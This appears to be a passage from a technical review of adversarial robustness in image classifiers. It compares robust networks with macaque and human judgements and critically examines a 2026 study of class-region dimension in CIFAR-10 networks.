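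Using decision variable correlation, Qian and colleagues found that adversarial training did not make networks more similar to two macaques. The recordings came from V4 and from IT, which receives input from V4.

| Compared with the macaques | Number of networks | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with ordinary training on ImageNet | 43 | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks | 9 | 0.27 |
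| Networks trained on larger or multimodal datasets | 13 | 0.24 |

The correlation between the two macaques was 0.57. The adversarially trained networks correlated with one another at 0.69 on average, so they had become more alike without becoming more like the monkeys. The data come from only two animals, with 100 neurons from each, so the small differences between groups of networks are uncertain, but the gap between networks and monkeys is large.

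These results are compatible with the neural control experiments. Control depends on which changes to an image affect a neuron, while decision variable correlation depends on whether a network and a monkey find the same pictures of cars easy or hard to tell from other objects. A robust network may respond to the changes that affect the neuron and still differ from the monkey in which pictures it finds hard.

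### Images that divide robust classifiers

Reznik and colleagues compared the class boundaries of robust networks with those of people using controversial stimuli, which are images that two models classify differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had tried this in 2020 with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. When an ordinary network disagreed with an adversarially trained one, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable, so people's answers revealed little about where they would place the boundary between two objects.

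To get more recognisable images, Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They searched over 130 numbers, of which 128 control the appearance of the picture and two control the mixture of two classes. For networks 1 and 2 with target classes A and B, the search minimised

Loss = −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B)

p₁(A) and p₂(B) are the probabilities that network 1 gives to class A and network 2 gives to class B. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, the loss is 4.6. A low loss therefore requires both networks to be confident in different answers. The search used trial and selection instead of gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it.

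The team used four robust ImageNet classifiers, which form six pairs, and eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. There were three images for each combination of network pair and ordered class pair, or 1,008 in total. Ten of the 60 participants judged each image. They chose between the two target classes, with no time limit, and rated their confidence.

| Classifier | Parameters | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Agreement with people |
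|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 86.6 million | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 62.3% | 49.3% |

The last column covers only the images designed to make that classifier disagree with another. None of the four scores differs significantly from 50%, the score for guessing. People were not guessing, since the majority vote of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. That range is the noise ceiling for the comparison.

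The design forced the four classifiers to average 50%, but individual classifiers could score higher or lower. Each image had two possible answers and the two networks being compared gave different ones, so every human answer agreed with exactly one of them. If one of the four had judged the images as people do, it could have scored about 86%, and the other three would then have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one of the networks. That network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images designed to make it disagree with another, close to the noise ceiling. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four was a much better model of human judgement than the others.

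Near-chance agreement on these images doesn't show that robust networks are no better than a coin toss at predicting people in general. Four networks that agreed with people on nearly all images could produce the same result if the search found their rare mistakes and each network made about as many as the others. But the mistakes were easy to find, since eight searches for each combination of networks and classes supplied 991 of the 1,008 images. The mistakes also occurred on unambiguous pictures. When all ten people chose the same class, one of the two networks still preferred the other class, and each network agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

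Taking confidence into account made a small difference. Reznik and colleagues compared how strongly people and networks favoured one class over the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. ResNet-101 scored 0.10 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

Networks that the search had not targeted give a better estimate of general agreement. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images designed to split the other three. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 additional robust classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These classifiers agreed with individual people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, with an average of 67.3%, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the networks' average margin above that level was a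 little over half of the margin between people. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images were chosen to divide similar networks.

Among the 17 classifiers, larger ones tended to have higher clean and robust accuracy, but they did not agree better with people. The correlations of human agreement with size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With 17 networks, a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. The largest classifier has 198 million parameters, about a fifth as many as AdvXL, the ImageNet network trained on over a billion web images.

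Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the limits of adversarial training, which controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs. Further away, the network isn't trained to put the boundary between a lion and a golden retriever where people would. Their study included no networks trained without adversarial training, so it can't show whether the method reduces the mismatch. Golan and colleagues' results on small images suggest that it does.

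Generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like and not just how to tell the classes apart, might do better. In the 2020 study, they predicted human judgements of digits and CIFAR-10 images better than ordinary classifiers did. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2024), cited by Reznik and colleagues, found that classifiers built from text-to-image models relied on shape much as people do and made similar errors. No one has tested whether such classifiers have more human-like boundaries on ImageNet.

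### Training towards brain recordings

A few teams have made networks more brain-like and then measured their robustness. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) trained networks to match recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex. According to Qian and colleagues' summary, this made the networks more robust to attack and brought their behaviour closer to people's. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* also reports that guiding a network with neural data makes it more robust. These experiments are better evidence than the correlations across Brain-Score models that alignment can improve robustness, because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect.

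Other brain-inspired improvements may be weaker than they first appeared. VOne networks begin with a fixed block that imitates V1, and earlier studies found them more robust than ordinary networks. Hoak and colleagues excluded all seven VOne models because AutoAttack could not run on them, a failure they attribute to altered or masked gradients. They suspect earlier tests overestimated how robust these networks are.

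The same doubt affects one result in the metamer study. Feather and colleagues compared a VOne network with a network designed to lose less information when it shrinks images internally. The two appeared equally robust, but people found the VOne network's metamers much harder to recognise. If the VOne network was less robust than the other, the comparison is weaker evidence that robustness and metamer recognisability are separate.

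A network can also be robust without resembling the brain. The most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were trained on attacked images, without any brain recordings, and robust networks trained this way still respond differently from people to Reznik and colleagues' images.

### Model size and human alignment

With adversarial training, robust accuracy rises slowly as models grow. Studies of whether alignment with humans also rises have produced conflicting results, partly because they use different measures. Qian and colleagues review several of these studies. Brain-Score results improve with ImageNet accuracy at first and then level off. One study found that neither scale nor design significantly improved the match to people's judgements of object similarity, and another found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. But Geirhos and colleagues (2021), using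 Cohen's kappa, found that models trained on larger and more varied datasets behaved more like people.

The weakness of kappa may explain that exception. Models trained on more data are more accurate on unusual images such as silhouettes, which brings their accuracy closer to people's. A large difference in accuracy lowers kappa, so narrowing it can raise the score even if the models' mistakes are no more like people's. Qian and colleagues reanalysed published answers to pictures reduced to their edges and found that kappa depended strongly on the difference in accuracy.

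By their own measure, however, higher accuracy went with lower similarity to the macaques among the 43 networks with ordinary training on ImageNet (a correlation of −0.70). The 13 networks trained on larger or multimodal datasets were the least similar group. Accuracy and data are only indirect indicators of size, but larger models usually have more of both, so the result gives no reason to expect size to help.

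*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) examined size more directly. It broke down the object similarities in 162 models into a small number of dimensions, then counted how often each dimension reappeared in other models. Models with more shared dimensions better predicted both macaque IT activity and human similarity judgements. Differences in model size, design, training data and performance did not explain why the shared dimensions emerged.

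Training method may matter more for shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* compared 86 models, and transformers trained without labels or on captioned images, including DINOv2 and SigLIP2, did best.

These results also matter for the label ceiling on CIFAR-10, which limits only networks that judge attacked images as people do. If larger robust networks are not becoming more human-like in their judgements, people's accuracy on those images is a poor guide to where the networks' accuracy will level off. But nearly all the evidence on alignment with human judgement comes from photographs larger than CIFAR-10 images, and nobody has tested whether larger robust CIFAR-10 networks agree more with people.

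## How large a region of image space a network accepts as one class

Robust networks still assign some images to classes that no person would choose. In March 2026, researchers proposed that attacks work because the set of images a network accepts as, for example, a cat is so large that part of it lies close to any other image. They measured the dimension of these sets for 18 published CIFAR-10 networks and found that it was lower in more robust networks. The correlation is clear, but the measured dimension depends heavily on how the researchers searched for images, and nobody has shown that reducing it would make a network robust.

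### Climbing from static to 90% confidence

The team defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. Every possible CIFAR-10 image lies in a 3,072-dimensional cube, and the manifold is a region of that cube.

To sample this region, the team started with random static and ran a search much like a PGD attack with no perturbation budget. The search raised the probability of the chosen class until the network's confidence passed 90%. The team collected up to a million images per class and avoided networks with gradient masking, which would have made the search much slower.

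### Two ways to estimate dimension

The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). Suppose a cloud of points in three dimensions has variances of 4, 1 and 1. The square of their sum is 36 and the sum of their squares is 18, so the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. Equal variances would give 3. Variances of 98, 1 and 1 give only 1.04, even though the points still vary in every direction.

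The two-nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In d dimensions, half of these ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500, so ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the team treats its high values as lower bounds.

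### The gap between networks and photographs

For comparison, the team applied the same estimates to photographs of each class.

| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 | At least 500 | About 20 |
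| CLIP, small images of a cat | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | At least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 | At least 3,450 | About 45 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 | Not estimated | Not estimated |

CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, so the team replaced the 90% rule with a minimum similarity of 0.6. This threshold excludes typical photographs of the object in the caption, which usually score only about 0.3 when the caption is simple. Static scores about 0.25. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", so the measured dimensions are weak evidence of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

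The team calls the gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Doubling the sides of a cube multiplies its volume by 8 in three dimensions and by 2^3060 in 3,060. But a high dimension does not guarantee a large volume. Halving a region's width in every direction leaves its participation ratio unchanged but divides its volume by 2^3072. The ten CIFAR-10 regions also cannot overlap, because no image can receive more than 90% confidence for two classes at once. On average, each region therefore fills at most a tenth of image space, even if every one has a dimension close to 3,072.

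### The ellipsoid model

To show why dimension might matter, the team replaced the network's region with an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts in different directions. It has d dimensions, a random centre and no thickness in the other D − d directions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²

R is the effective radius, defined as the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii:

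R = √[(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²)/d]

The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid has no thickness adds an average of 1/6 to a random image's squared distance from it. Along the d directions in which it has thickness, a random image typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of that length beyond R adds to the distance from the ellipsoid.

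In a simulation with 3,072 dimensions and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The squared distance between two random images is typically 512. The formula shows the same downward trend, giving 510 at d = 10 and 262 at d = 1,500. At d = 3,072, where R is about 19.3, it gives only 11, well below the simulated 50, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores the effect of its short radii.

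The link to real attacks is weaker. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, while changing every value by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.7. An attack of that size on a typical random image would not reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. With these radii, the ellipsoid also can't fit inside the cube of possible images, because its volume is more than 10^250 times the cube's. The model shows how dimension could affect distance, but it can't predict a network's robust accuracy.

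### Results for 18 networks

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have regions that are lower-dimensional and further from a random image. The team tested both predictions on one ordinary and 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the public leaderboard. Average dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a two-neighbour estimate of about 150, still well above the values for photographs, which were about 10 and 24 respectively.

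The table shows four of the networks, with the classes for which the team gave figures.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Static |
| 43.2% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.0% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Some recognisable dogs and horses |
| 71.1% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Some recognisable horses, dogs and deer |

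Only the classes with the lowest-dimensional regions, in the most robust networks, produced images that people could recognise. Most samples still looked like noise, even from robust networks. In the network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the region for "frog" has nearly as high a dimension as the regions of the ordinary network. A network can evidently become much more robust overall while some of its regions hardly shrink in dimension.

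The prediction about distance also held. The squared distance from static to the sampled region was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest. Searches that started from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with those from static. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same two trends, with the confidence threshold lowered to 80%.

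Two of the 180 combinations of network and class are missing because the search never succeeded. One is the "horse" class for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which was the most robust in the test. That network's average therefore leaves out a class that had one of the lowest dimensions in a similar network.

### How much comes from the static

The starting images already have a high dimension. A million samples of unmodified static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR size, slightly below 3,072 because of sampling error, and about 131,000 at ImageNet size. These are almost exactly the values reported for the two ordinary networks. An ordinary network needs only a tiny change to classify static as a cat with high confidence, so the search ends very near its starting image and the estimate mostly measures the static.

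The two successful predictions are therefore not independent. A search that travels a short distance keeps nearly all the randomness of its starting images, which produces a high dimension. A longer search can introduce more shared features, such as outlines and patches of colour, which lower the dimension. Changing a robust network's answer takes a larger change to the image, so robustness and dimension would be somewhat correlated even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

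An informal check, posted online in reply to the study, shows how much the estimated dimension depends on the starting image. Searches that began from images of a single colour gave a participation ratio of about 3 and a two-neighbour estimate of about 13. These low numbers are no more the "true" dimension than the high ones. A fairer test would run the search from many kinds of image and see whether the 18 networks kept the same order.

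Another problem with the two-neighbour estimate is that, with unlimited samples spread throughout the region, it should approach 3,072 for every network, robust or not. This is because a network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so an image at 95% confidence stays above 90% after any small enough change, in any direction in the 3,072-dimensional image space. The differences between networks describe how the samples are spread at the distances the team could observe, and they may not persist at smaller distances.

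### The choice of 90% confidence

A fixed confidence threshold selects different kinds of images for robust and ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 test images, ordinary networks often assign the right class at least 95% confidence, while robust ones typically assign it 60% to 70%. The 90% region therefore includes many everyday photographs for an ordinary network, but mainly images with unusually high confidence for a robust one, and these may well vary less.

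Confidence can also change without any change in robustness. Suppose a network gives one class 65% and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. Doubling all its raw outputs raises the 65% to about 97% but leaves every decision, and therefore true robust accuracy, the same. It also changes the 90% region and may change that region's measured dimension. Setting each network's threshold at its own typical confidence on test photographs would remove most of this problem.

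*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2026 study, used a 50% confidence threshold and found a quite different pattern. Its method cuts a random flat slice through image space, starting from a training photograph of another class, and searches the slice for an image that the network assigns to the target class. Two flat surfaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space around them. Image space here has 3,072 dimensions, so if a slice needs 20 dimensions before the search reaches 50% confidence, the class region has about 3,072 − 20 = 3,052 dimensions.

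By this measure, networks that were more robust to random noise and common image corruptions had higher-dimensional regions, as did networks trained on more data. Combining several networks was the only change Fort and colleagues tried that both improved performance and lowered the dimension. These results don't directly contradict the 2026 study, because resisting noise is much easier than resisting an optimised attack. But they show that a lower dimension is not a general sign of a better or more reliable network.

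### Photographs are only part of what people accept

The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures for networks cover every kind of input the search can find, while the human figures come from collections of photographs. People also recognise cats in drawings, tinted pictures and grainy photographs. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat changes it in all 3,072 directions without hiding the cat, so the set of images that people accept has full dimension in the strict sense.

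In the online reply, adding noise to recognisable images gave a dimension of about 250 by both estimates, which matches the participation ratio of the most robust networks. A human dimension of 10 to 20 is therefore the wrong target, although those networks still don't accept the same images as people, since most of their samples look like noise. For a better comparison, people could label images from a broad search, and the dimension could be estimated from the images they accept.

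The study's treatment of natural photographs as a tiny part of image space is better supported. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They drew a box around each class, aligned with the main directions in which its images vary. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box filled about e^(−0.80 × 3,072) of the cube of all possible images, or less than one part in 10^1000. At 96 by 96 pixels, the multiplier rose from 0.80 to 2.91, so the volume shrank even faster than the increase in dimensions alone would imply.

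The networks were nevertheless easier to fool at higher resolution. Fooling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 90% of the seed images took a typical change of about 4/255 per value at 64 by 64 pixels but only 1.7/255 at 400 by 400. Small natural classes therefore don't guarantee a robust classifier, which fits the idea that the network's own regions matter. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure those regions, and they leave open whether the vulnerability comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

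### Whether a smaller region would make a network robust

The 2026 team's claim that robustness cannot be achieved unless the dimensions of human and machine regions align is too strong if taken literally. Yang and colleagues' measurements imply that a classifier can withstand every 8/255 attack on the CIFAR-10 training images by giving every picture within 8/255 of a training image that image's label. If such a classifier calls everything else a horse, its "horse" region covers almost all of image space, yet it is just as robust on the training images. It would also call nearly every new photograph a horse. The claim could still hold for networks that work on new images, but that would need separate evidence.

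Lower dimension may not be sufficient for robustness either. A filter that rejected anything resembling static would remove most of an ordinary network's samples without protecting photographs from small changes. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce dimension, so the test can't separate the effect of lower dimension from the other effects of adversarial training. A direct experiment would be to train a network with a penalty for high-confidence answers to static, but without attacked photographs, and measure whether its robust accuracy rose.

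Other researchers explain the same weakness differently. Haldar (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, attributes it partly to training that stops before the network's behaviour away from natural images has settled. Longer training or a more powerful optimiser improved robustness significantly, even without adversarial training. This could be compatible with the geometric account, since unfinished training might be why the regions are so large. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, instead attribute the weakness to the way networks compress features, and prove that robustness can worsen as the number of input values grows.

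### Model size or robust training

The 18-network test doesn't show that dimension falls as models grow. According to RobustBench, the ordinary network is a WideResNet-28-10 and the one with 71.1% robust accuracy is a modified WideResNet-70-16. The more robust network is larger, but it was also trained adversarially and with 50 million generated images. In the most direct test of size, Fort and colleagues widened an ordinary WideResNet while keeping its depth at 28 layers, and the dimension of its class regions rose.

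Comparisons that hold the design fixed suggest training matters more. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70 on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they found the shortest change that altered the network's classification, then the shortest at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also tested random directions between these.

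For one ordinary network, moving any tested image along any of the first ten directions caused an error within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, the usual perturbation budget. With adversarial training, accuracy at that distance was 65% along the first direction and 87% along the tenth, compared with 91% on unaltered images. Adversarial training also made the class boundaries flatter. Changing the network's design had much less effect on distance and curvature. The nearby errors formed broad, continuous regions rather than isolated points, which supports part of the geometric account.

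However, Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually surrounded an image with a wider mix of wrong classes that were less closely related to it in meaning, so the robust boundaries were not clearly more human-like. Their measurements cover at most 50 of the 3,072 directions around each photograph, so they can't give the size of a whole class region.

The networks from Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling runs would allow a better test of the effect of size, because they differ widely in size but share a training recipe. Nobody appears to have measured their perceptual manifolds.
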